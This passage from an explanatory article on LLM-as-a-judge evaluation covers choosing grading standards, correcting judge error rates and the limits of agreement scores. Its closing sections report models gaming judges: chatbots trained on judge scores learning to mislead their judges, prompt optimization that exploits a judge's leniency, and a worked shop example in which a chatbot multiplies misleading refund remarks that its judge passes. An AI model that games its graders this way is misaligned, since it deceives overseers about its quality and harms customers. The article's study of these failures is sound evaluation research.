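Mistral Small's rise from 0.06 to 1.00 is also suspicious. Raising $\beta$ can only turn comments from not toxic to toxic. If Mistral Small's own decisions stayed the same, it must have flagged at least 94% of the comments, and it became the best judge because nearly all of them came to count as toxic under the assumed human standard. The study is good evidence that the ranking depends on $\beta$, but the researchers assumed $\beta$, which a developer can instead measure by asking raters. According to Guerdan's software page, about 100 items with both a single grade and a response set are enough to estimate the response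 sets for the rest reasonably well.

### Should the judge reproduce the spread?

A developer who cares about the spread of opinion needs more from the judge than one grade. The model assigns a probability to every possible grade before it writes one, and Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the average grade, weighted by these probabilities, consistently worked better than the single most likely grade. They tested how well judges predict human preferences, which doesn't show that a judge's probabilities resemble the split of opinion in a group of people. If 40% of agents would fail an answer, a judge might give FAIL a probability of 40% because it has recognized the disagreement, or because it hasn't understood the answer.

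The best argument for matching the spread of labels is that a majority vote discards information. An answer that six of ten agents pass needs different treatment from one that all ten pass, even though the majority label for both is PASS. Ke and colleagues kept all five raters' labels in their benchmark for a similar reason.

However, the spread of labels depends on who the raters are. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that people's toxicity ratings varied with their own experience of harassment, whether they belonged to a group that harassers often target, and their attitude to filtering online discussion. A different mix of raters would therefore produce a different spread, and sometimes a different majority. Collecting more labels from the same mix doesn't settle whose opinions should count.

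The shop also still has to decide whether to send each answer. It holds back any answer that half the agents could fail, but that threshold is a choice about risk, and labels alone can't determine the right one. A chatbot for children might hold back an answer if one adult in ten objected. Response sets make this choice visible, whereas under forced choice it depends on how each rater habitually settles doubtful cases.

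Tired agents may also choose "either" to avoid thinking, and the shop may then mistake a lack of effort for real ambiguity. If most agents choose "either" for the same kind of answer, the shop should first try to write a clearer rule. Guerdan accepts that better definitions reduce ambiguity but argues that they seldom remove it for qualities such as helpfulness.

### Experts as the standard

A majority of ordinary raters is a poor standard if most of them lack the knowledge needed to grade well. The study in Rwanda is a good test of whether a judge can replace raters who have that knowledge. The questions came from community health workers, who provide basic care and sometimes need a clinician's advice. Five language models and a local clinician answered each question. The evaluating clinicians then scored about 3,000 answers to 524 questions, rating each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria,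 including logical reasoning, possible harm and understanding of the local context.

Williams and colleagues counted a judge as matching the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 did best among single judges, matching on 4 of the 11 criteria. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, matched on 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1. Gemini was too lenient on 8 criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on 8. A weighted panel of judges matched on 5, but the researchers chose the weights to fit the same human scores, so that gain may be inflated.

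This test compares averages, so a judge that scored half the answers a point too high and the other half a point too low would match the clinicians' average perfectly. Agreement on individual answers may therefore be worse than "4 of 11" implies, and the low kappas between judges and clinicians also suggest this.

However, nobody had tuned these judges. All five received the same prompt, with the scoring guide, four scored examples and an instruction to ignore length. Williams and colleagues expect that adding Rwandan clinical guidelines and information about local diseases to the prompt might narrow the gap. They also point to OpenAI's HealthBench, in which GPT-4.1 matched experts on all 34 criteria. HealthBench uses yes-or-no criteria written for each case, such as whether the answer gives the right dose. These require much less inference than rating "potential for demographic bias" on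 a five-point scale.

The clinicians were not a neutral standard either. Their odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times as great when a fellow clinician had written the answer. Gemini favored its own model family more than the other judges favored theirs, but its odds rose by a factor of only 1.66. Some of the clinicians' preference may have been justified, because local clinicians know which drugs and clinics are available. In other respects, tuning the judges to match the clinicians would probably have improved them. An increase of one standard deviation in answer length multiplied the odds of a higher score by 1.20 for clinicians, 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini.

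Experts are also expensive. The clinicians earned about $9.17 per answer, at least 75 times what any of the judges cost. A companion study, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, calculates that checking one answer per working day for each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the clinicians' rate. Experts can realistically label a tuning set and regular samples, but not everything the judge will grade.

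### When experts disagree

The clinicians in Rwanda worked in two groups, each with two evaluators and a supervisor. The evaluators scored the answers separately, then discussed any scores that differed by more than one point. They couldn't agree on 18 cases, which the researchers removed.

Discussion is a sensible method, and committees that write clinical guidelines use a similar one. But Williams and colleagues kept no record of how the scores changed, so nobody can tell whether the discussions corrected oversights or one clinician gave in to another. Removing the unresolved cases also makes the task look slightly more clear-cut than it is. A developer who follows this method should keep the original scores and the unresolved cases.

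The next step depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose a health worker asks an AI system about a child with a fever, and the system advises treating the child at home and checking again tomorrow. One clinician fails the answer and another passes it.

- If the second clinician overlooked that the child is two months old, discussion will correct the label.
- If the clinicians follow different guidelines, the health service has to decide which one applies. A third clinician's vote would only show which guideline that person learned.
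- If both courses are acceptable in this case, the label should allow both. Tuning the judge to either grade would teach it a distinction that doesn't exist.

Later events can sometimes show whether the experts were right. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, the plan for another study in Rwanda, has panels of three doctors review transcripts of consultations. They first use only what was known that day to decide whether a referral to a clinic was appropriate. They then learn what had happened to the patient 5 or 14 days later and decide whether the referral was correct.

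Experts' labels of whether a decision was appropriate can differ from labels based on the outcome. If a health worker sensibly refers a child with worrying symptoms who turns out to have a cold, the referral was appropriate although the child didn't need it. A judge given only the transcript should usually be tuned to the appropriateness labels, because the transcript doesn't show the outcome. Outcome labels are still useful for checking whether the experts' idea of "appropriate" leads to good care.

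### Known answers

If most raters remember an old delivery fee, a judge that uses the current fee is right to disagree with them. On factual criteria like this, agreement with the raters is useful only as far as they are correct.

*JudgeBench* scores judges against known correct answers instead of raters' labels. It uses difficult questions that GPT-4o, a strong model, answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, and pairs a correct response with an incorrect one. Since the same model wrote both, a judge can't rely much on differences in style. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. Of the 350 pairs, 154 test general knowledge and the rest test reasoning, mathematics and programming.

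The case for this approach gets stronger as questions get harder. Raters can easily see whether an answer is polite or follows instructions, but those without the training or time to check a difficult proof may choose the longer or more plausible answer. The crowdworkers who missed most of the errors in assertive answers had the same problem with much easier material.

Models have improved quickly on these pairs. *JudgeProfile* (2026) gives accuracies of 71% to 94% for seven recent models in one condition and 67% to 87% in another, compared with about 57% for GPT-4o in 2024. The comparison is rough because, judging by the percentages, the newer results seem to cover only the 154 knowledge pairs, not the full set.

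High accuracy on such questions doesn't prove that a judge is better than human raters, because that comparison requires both to grade the same items. Direct evidence is limited. A second person who regraded disputed TREC 2024 passages agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the first rater, and some judges in the *AltRA-Test* photograph task were at least as accurate as the average person. So some judges outperform some raters, but developers have to show this on their own task before blaming mismatches on rater error.

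The main objection to known answers is that they are easiest to find where a judge is least needed. If a program can look up the delivery fee, the shop doesn't need a language model to check it. Known answers are more useful for testing the judge. The shop can mix 50 answers with verifiable facts into the judge's work, and if the judge fails many of them, the shop shouldn't trust it on facts that are harder to check. Passing is weaker evidence of how the judge will do on those facts, because a judge that handles fees well might still misread a complicated guarantee.

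Correctness is also only part of quality. *JudgeBench* proposes that a response should first follow the instructions, then be correct, and then suit people's taste in style. Under this order, if a user asks for the capital of Spain, the wrong answer "Barcelona" should beat "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't answer the question. The order is sensible for exam questions, but it is a judgement about what matters. A customer might reasonably prefer a clear answer with a trivial mistake to a correct one that nobody can follow.

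### A written policy

The best argument for making a written policy the standard is that the shop's manager, not the agents, is responsible for what the chatbot promises. Human labels are then a way to test whether people and the judge read the policy the same way.

Suppose the policy lets only a person offer a refund above €100. A customer's lamp arrives broken, and the chatbot offers to refund the full €120. Most of the agents pass the answer because they would have done the same, but the judge fails it. Under majority labels, this counts as an error by the judge, and an optimizer might add a sentence to its prompt that permits refunds for broken goods, which would change the shop's refund policy without anyone deciding to.

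If the policy is the standard, the judge is right and the labels are wrong. But if experienced agents consistently think a full refund is the right response, the €100 limit may be out of date. The manager can raise the limit, or keep it and remind the agents of it.

Without a written policy, the choice of model can end up setting the rule. PsyPost's *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies, new study reveals* reports University of Pennsylvania research that found one moderation system may flag a comment as hateful while another accepts it. A website that installs one of these systems also adopts its definition of hate speech, possibly without having read it.

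Policies leave things out. Williams and colleagues note that even clinical guidelines, which are written by committees of specialists, rarely cover every case, and that many poorer countries lack a full set. Criteria drift makes this worse, because people discover what they want from a policy partly by grading outputs. Someone also has to interpret the policy. When two readers disagree over whether "most customers get their money within a week" is a promise, the wording alone won't settle it, and the shop has to rely on a person's label again.

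That label is better founded than a majority vote, though, because the person has to point to a passage and others can challenge the reading. The shop could have its agents mark each disputed answer as permitted by the policy, forbidden by it, or not covered. It can test the judge's reading only on the first two groups. The manager has to decide the cases in the third, and the shop should leave those answers out of tuning until then.

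### Which target for which criterion?

Most judge prompts contain several kinds of criterion, and each needs its own target:

| What the criterion measures | Example | Target | What to do with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people like | Is the answer friendly? | The majority of the people it is for, or their split | Usually correct the judge |
| A quality with several reasonable readings | Is the reply too blunt? | Response sets, with a threshold set in advance | Check whether the judge's grade is one that enough raters accept |
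| Specialist judgement | Is it safe to treat the child at home? | Experts who grade separately and then discuss | Find out whether the cause is an oversight, a different guideline or a real choice |
| A fact | Is the delivery fee correct? | The known answer | Correct whichever is wrong |
| A rule that somebody is responsible for | Did the chatbot offer a refund it may not offer? | The written policy | Correct the judge or the label, or change the policy |

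Overall helpfulness is the hardest case because it mixes all of these. Customers are the best authority on whether an answer helped them, but they can't always tell whether it was true. The shop could let customers' opinions decide between two answers only if both pass the checks on facts and policy. This would sometimes reject the answer that most people prefer. The shop should record how often that happens, because a high rate would suggest either that its customers are easily misled or that its policy is too strict.

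## When is a judge with high agreement still unfit to compare or train models?

An agreement score measures a judge's average performance on one sample of answers. If a developer uses the judge to compare two systems, the judge's mistakes may hurt one more than the other. Training a system on the judge's grades may also change the system's answers until they no longer resemble the sample.

### Correcting a failure rate

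The furniture shop's judge catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly fails 10% of good ones. Suppose the shop is choosing between its current chatbot, which gives a bad answer 10% of the time, and a new one that does so 5% of the time. The judge will fail

$$0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.90 = 17\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 13.5\%$$

of their answers. Both figures are too high because false alarms on good answers outnumber missed failures, but the order is right.

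If the shop knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards. As before, the judge fails a share $r = f + J\pi$ of the answers, where $f$ is its false-alarm rate and $\pi$ the true failure rate. Youden's $J$ is $c - f$, with $c$ the share of bad answers caught, so

$$\pi = \frac{r-f}{c-f}$$

This formula turns 17% back into 10% and 13.5% back into 5%. It is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is using an imperfect test.

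Dividing by $J$ magnifies errors. If the shop's estimate of the false-alarm rate is off by 2 points, the current chatbot's corrected failure rate is off by about 2.6 points. With a $J$ of 0.20, it would be off by about 9 points.

### When the judge's error rates differ between systems

Now suppose the new chatbot more often refers customers to a person when the policy pages are silent, and the judge wrongly fails many of these referrals. Its false-alarm rate on the new chatbot's answers is 15% instead of 10%:

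| | Current chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 10% | 5% |
| Share the judge fails | 17% | 18.25% |
| Corrected with the current chatbot's error rates | 10% | 11.8% |
| Corrected with each chatbot's own error rates | 10% | 5% |
| Judge's agreement with the agents | 89% | 85% |

The better chatbot now looks worse, and correcting the scores with the old error rates widens the false gap. This problem barely shows in the agreement scores.

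High agreement does little to guarantee that a judge compares models correctly. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 89% agreement could overrate one system by 11 points and underrate another by 11, so in the worst case only true gaps of more than 22 points are safe. Real judges' errors are seldom that lopsided, but a judge that is weaker than the systems it grades can come close. Suppose a judge's own answers to true-or-false questions serve as the answer key, and every system is right wherever the judge is right. When a system also correctly answers a question the judge got wrong, that answer counts as a mistake, so the ranking comes out exactly backwards. In a more realistic test on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key strongly scrambled the ranking of the top ten models,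 although 79% of those answers were correct.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when judges compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral Large's judgments put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction using shared error rates put it 33 points behind. Mistral Large was very poor at grading Gemma's biology answers, with a $J$ of only 0.09, so a developer who checked would have had clear warning.

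The mathematics results are more worrying for developers with a decent judge. The two models were practically equal (a true gap of 0.3 points), and the better of the two judges had a $J$ of 0.64 for one and 0.67 for the other. The shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in $J$ between systems but warns that a small difference doesn't make a shared correction safe. One reason is that $J$ combines two error rates, so developers should compare both rates across systems. If the false-alarm rate is 5 points higher for one system and the miss rate is 5 points lower, $J$ is unchanged, but the judge still fails 5 points more of that system's answers.

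### Two judges, two conclusions

Kochelka and colleagues tested whether language models write less faithful sentences when the facts they receive are false. Nine models wrote sentences from true facts and from counterfactual versions with some of the names or dates swapped. The penalty for counterfactual facts was −0.049 on the five-point scale when Kimi K3 scored the outputs, and −0.177 when DeepSeek V4 Pro scored the same outputs. The study found almost no effect with Kimi as the judge, but would have reported a clear one with DeepSeek.

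DeepSeek's overall agreement on the tuning sample wouldn't have exposed the problem. Its kappa was an unimpressive 0.555, but 80.9% of its scores were within one point of the human score, and neither number shows whether the errors favor one kind of input. The researchers became suspicious because its kappa was much lower on held-out items and they had other judges to compare it with.

Kimi was biased too. On the 648 outputs that people had scored, its scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for true facts but only 0.16 for counterfactual ones. The 0.19-point gap is almost four times the penalty measured with Kimi's scores. Subtracting the gap from the penalty would be wrong because the labelled sample had a different mix of outputs from the full data, but even the sign of the true effect is uncertain. Kochelka and colleagues treat the effect as small and hard to separate from the judge's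 bias. Anyone comparing groups should calculate the average signed difference between judge and raters for each group, since a single figure for the whole sample can hide a difference in bias between groups.

### Correcting the average with a few human labels

A developer can also correct the judge's average without estimating its error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that combines a few human labels with many machine predictions and gives valid confidence intervals however bad the predictions are. The version in *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, $\lambda$, for how much to rely on the predictions. For a failure rate, the estimate is

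$$\hat{\pi} = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(\bar{g}_{all} - \bar{g}_{lab})$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the share of a random labelled sample that people mark as failing, $\bar{g}_{lab}$ is the share of that sample the judge marks as failing, and $\bar{g}_{all}$ is the share the judge marks as failing in a much larger unlabelled set.

Suppose the agents grade 400 random answers from the current chatbot and fail 10%. The judge fails 19% of those 400 but only 17% of another 10,000. The labelled sample probably contains slightly more bad answers than usual, so the estimate should come down. The best $\lambda$ for this judge is about 0.43, which gives

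$$10\% + 0.43 \times (17\% - 19\%) \approx 9.1\%$$

The standard error falls from 1.5 points with the human labels alone to about 1.25. The original method in effect fixes $\lambda$ at 1, which would raise the standard error to about 1.7. With this judge, the shop would therefore get a more precise estimate by ignoring the 10,000 grades than by giving them full weight.

To compare the two chatbots, the agents must label a random sample from each, because the correction for one doesn't apply to the other. In Fiedler's mathematics test, this approach estimated the gap at −0.8 points with the better judge, close to the true gap of 0.3, and the interval included zero. In biology, it correctly identified which chatbot was ahead, but with Mistral Large as the judge it estimated a lead of 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and the interval excluded the true value. When a judge is that poor, a developer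 should make a weaker claim or collect more labels.

### How many labels can a judge save?

The saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's grades and the human labels. With plenty of judged answers, the human labels are worth

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as many labels without a judge. For the current chatbot, $\rho^2$ is 0.31, so 400 labels do the work of about 580. For the new one, on which the judge raises more false alarms, $\rho^2$ is 0.13 and 400 labels do the work of about 460. A judge that passes everything would have 90% agreement on the current chatbot and save nothing.

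Dorner and colleagues prove that $\tau$ can't exceed 2 if the judge's agreement is at least 50% but no higher than the share of the system's answers that are good. The shop's judge meets that condition, with 89% agreement on a chatbot whose answers are good 90% of the time. The limit holds however many answers the judge grades, and it also applies to any other unbiased method that uses only the two sets of grades.

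The proof assumes pass-or-fail labels on a random sample. Better sampling might do somewhat better, and a judge that gives probabilities instead of grades can save more, though Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference with such judges. The condition about agreement matters most. If grading is much easier than answering, a judge can make far fewer mistakes than the system it grades, and the limit rises. It is 4 when the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system. A judge given the policy pages might reach that on some of the shop's criteria.

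In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Those models are old, but the limit depends on how good the judge is relative to the model it judges, so it should still apply to the newest models, which have no stronger judge.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that when two systems are compared, the share of human labels an automatic metric saves is roughly the square of the correlation between two score differences. One is the difference between people's scores for the two systems' outputs on the same input, and the other is the difference between the metric's scores for those outputs. A correlation of 0.63 saves about 40% of the labels. A developer who always plans to correct the judge with human labels could tune the prompt to this correlation instead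 of to agreement. Scoring every output one point too low would not reduce the judge's correlation.

### Deciding whether a system is good enough

Sometimes the shop only needs to know whether a chatbot's failure rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the limit into one for the judge's grades. If the manager will release a chatbot only if fewer than 10% of its answers are bad, and the judge has its usual error rates, the judge should fail fewer than

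$$f + (c-f)\,\alpha = 0.10 + 0.70 \times 0.10 = 17\%$$

where $\alpha$ is the manager's limit. Because human labels supply only estimates of $c$ and $f$, the method then lowers the limit to

$$17\% - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.17 \times 0.83}{N} + \alpha^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{n_{bad}} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{n_{good}}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of judged answers, and $n_{bad}$ and $n_{good}$ are the numbers of answers people labelled bad and good. The factor 1.645 is meant to keep the chance of approving a chatbot that should fail to at most 5%.

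Suppose a chatbot's true failure rate is 5%, the agents have labelled 400 of its answers (20 bad and 380 good), and the judge has graded 10,000. The limit falls to 14.2%. The judge should fail about 13.5% of the answers, so the chatbot has about a 66% chance of approval. If the shop had ignored the judge's grades and tested the 400 human labels directly, the chance would have been about 99%.

Feng and colleagues derive the condition for the judge to help when both samples are large:

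$$(c-f)^2 > \frac{\alpha^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{\pi} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{1-\pi}}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

For the shop's judge, the left side is 0.49 and the right side is 2.29, so it doesn't meet the condition. A judge that caught 95% of failures and wrongly failed 2% of good answers would meet it, with 0.86 on the left and 0.55 on the right.

The theorem in *Noisy but Valid* allows the risk of a wrong approval to exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks with the square roots of the three sample sizes, although the paper describes the risk as strictly controlled. With only 20 bad answers, that amount may not be negligible. The guarantee also requires the developer to choose the judge on different labels, so the shop can't reuse the validation set it used to pick its prompt. In the experiments, prediction-powered inference was usually more likely to approve good systems. The advantage of the method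 in *Noisy but Valid* is that it makes the judge's error rates explicit, which helps a developer choose or repair a judge. It uses one pair of error rates for all of a system's answers, whereas *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version that lets them vary between kinds of output.

### Why training changes the answers

These corrections fix an average, but training uses individual grades. Many training methods compare several answers to the same question and reinforce the ones with the highest grades. Subtracting the same bias from every grade doesn't change their order, so training still reinforces any wrong answers that the judge graded highest.

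Suppose that 2 in every 100 of the chatbot's answers are bad ones that the judge misses. In one of them, the chatbot mentions that other customers have received late refunds, and the judge always passes remarks like this although customers take them as promises. On the tuning sample, this flaw costs the judge one point of agreement. Now the shop trains the chatbot on the judge's grades. Such remarks always earn a pass, so the chatbot makes them more often. If their share rises to 30% and the other answers stay as good as before, the results are:

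| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention other customers' refunds | 1% | 30% |
| Answers the judge passes | 83% | 88% |
| Answers the agents would pass | 90% | 64% |
| Judge's agreement with the agents | 89% | 63% |

The judge passes more of the chatbot's answers even as the chatbot gets much worse. The original agreement score was correct, but it was measured on answers that the chatbot no longer gives.

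Rewriting the chatbot's own prompt to raise the judge's scores can have a similar effect. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for four models answering Swiss law exam questions. An optimizer rewrote the models' instructions using grades and comments from either a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, or a strict one, DeepSeek-V3. On 2,541 new questions, scores from the judge used in the optimization rose by 2.79 to 6.74 points out of 100.

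Some of these gains were specific to the judge. Prompts optimized for the strict judge raised the lenient judge's scores by 1.00 to 5.77 points. With every model, this was less than the gain from prompts optimized for the lenient judge. The strict judge's prompts contained narrow instructions that seem to come from particular training questions, such as which article of the criminal code not to discuss in a defamation case. Prompts optimized for the lenient judge gave more general advice about structure and raised the strict judge's scores by 3.50 to 12.06 points. With three of the four models, they raised the strict judge's scores more than the prompts optimized for that judge did.

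Elganayni and colleagues recommend optimizing against lenient judges. Two judges are too few to support that recommendation, because Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 differ in much more than strictness. The study also provides little evidence on whether the answers became legally sounder. The researchers reviewed ten questions, chosen because their scores had risen most, and found the new answers more detailed and legally plausible. All the improved answers were also longer. A gain that carries over to another judge is a good sign, but two judges can both favor longer answers.

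### Does agreement predict the quality of the trained model?

The best recent evidence suggests that a judge with high agreement can still fail badly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of human raters and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges reasoned before scoring and others did not. On a fixed test set, this training greatly narrowed the gap between the two kinds in how well they agreed with gpt-oss-120b. The researchers then trained chatbots on the judges' scores.

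Chatbots trained with the non-reasoning judges earned higher and higher scores from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Giving these judges detailed criteria written by gpt-oss-120b didn't solve the problem, which suggests that rewriting a training judge's prompt may not fix it. Chatbots trained with the reasoning judges scored very well with gpt-oss-120b, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the chatbots had learned to mislead the judges. One, based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4.1 as the judge, ahead of much stronger models. A high score from a second or third judge therefore didn't prove quality. The study retrained its judges' weights and used no human labels as the standard, so the size of the effect may differ for a tuned prompt, but the mechanism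 doesn't depend on how the developer made the judge.

A judge with lower agreement can also be more useful for training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had judges grade answers to medical and scientific questions, either true or false on each criterion or from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the 0–10 scale lowered the judge's accuracy in all four settings, yet models trained on its scores did better in seven of eight comparisons. The likely reason is that finer scores break more ties. The training method compares eight answers to each question, and the model learns nothing from them if all eight get the same reward.

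Accuracy still matters. In the same study, asking for the verdict before the explanation gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings and the best trained model in 12 of 16. But most differences between trained models were small, and language models supplied both the correct labels and the final scores, so people might rank the results differently.

An unchanged agreement score doesn't show that training went well, either. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model served as its own judge during training on moral arguments. On a fixed set of argument pairs, it picked the argument people preferred about 82% of the time both before and after training, but the paper reports that the model had become more pliable. In search, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* that some judges agreed with people about as well as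 people agree with each other but called too many passages relevant. They warn that a search system trained on such labels could inherit the bias.

### Can repeated human checks keep a judge usable?

Developers don't have to rely on the original sample. People can label new outputs as they appear, as Netflix's raters do every week with its live explanations, and developers can revise the judge when it agrees less with those labels. Kleinkop and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which newly checked cases are used to improve the prompt and the revised prompt exposes further failures.

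Some judges hold up under such checks. For *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated 150 outputs from 11 models without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.786 for the judge and 0.807 for a human rater, each compared with the average of the other two raters. However, this judge measured the results of training, while a separate one supplied the rewards, a sensible precaution that gave the models less opportunity to exploit the measuring judge's mistakes.

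Human checks can also confirm that a gain is real. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four judges preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's in 56.7% to 62.0% of blind comparisons. The majority of human raters preferred the trained model's answer in 50.7% and the original's in 8.7%, with ties in the rest. The raters saw more ties than the judges did, but they also clearly favored the trained model. The comparison was small, and the raters weren't experts, so they could have missed subtler faults.

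The shop could detect the judge's decline more easily by checking answers the judge passed than by checking random ones. Early in training, when only 5% of answers mention other customers' refunds, the judge's overall agreement would have fallen from 89% to about 85%, a drop that 100 random labels could easily miss. But if the agents graded 100 answers that the judge had passed, they would find about 7 bad ones instead of 2 or 3. The answers should always come from the latest version of the chatbot.

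Repeated checks work better against flaws that raters can recognize than against confident factual errors of the kind that crowdworkers missed, because the chatbot can learn to make errors that both the raters and the judge miss. They also require more labeling than a single tuning round. Each time the shop repairs the judge and resumes training, the chatbot may learn to exploit another flaw, and the agents need to label new answers to detect it. If the judge's pass rate keeps rising while the agents' pass rate on new answers stops rising or falls, the shop should go back to an earlier version of the chatbot before it repairs the judge.
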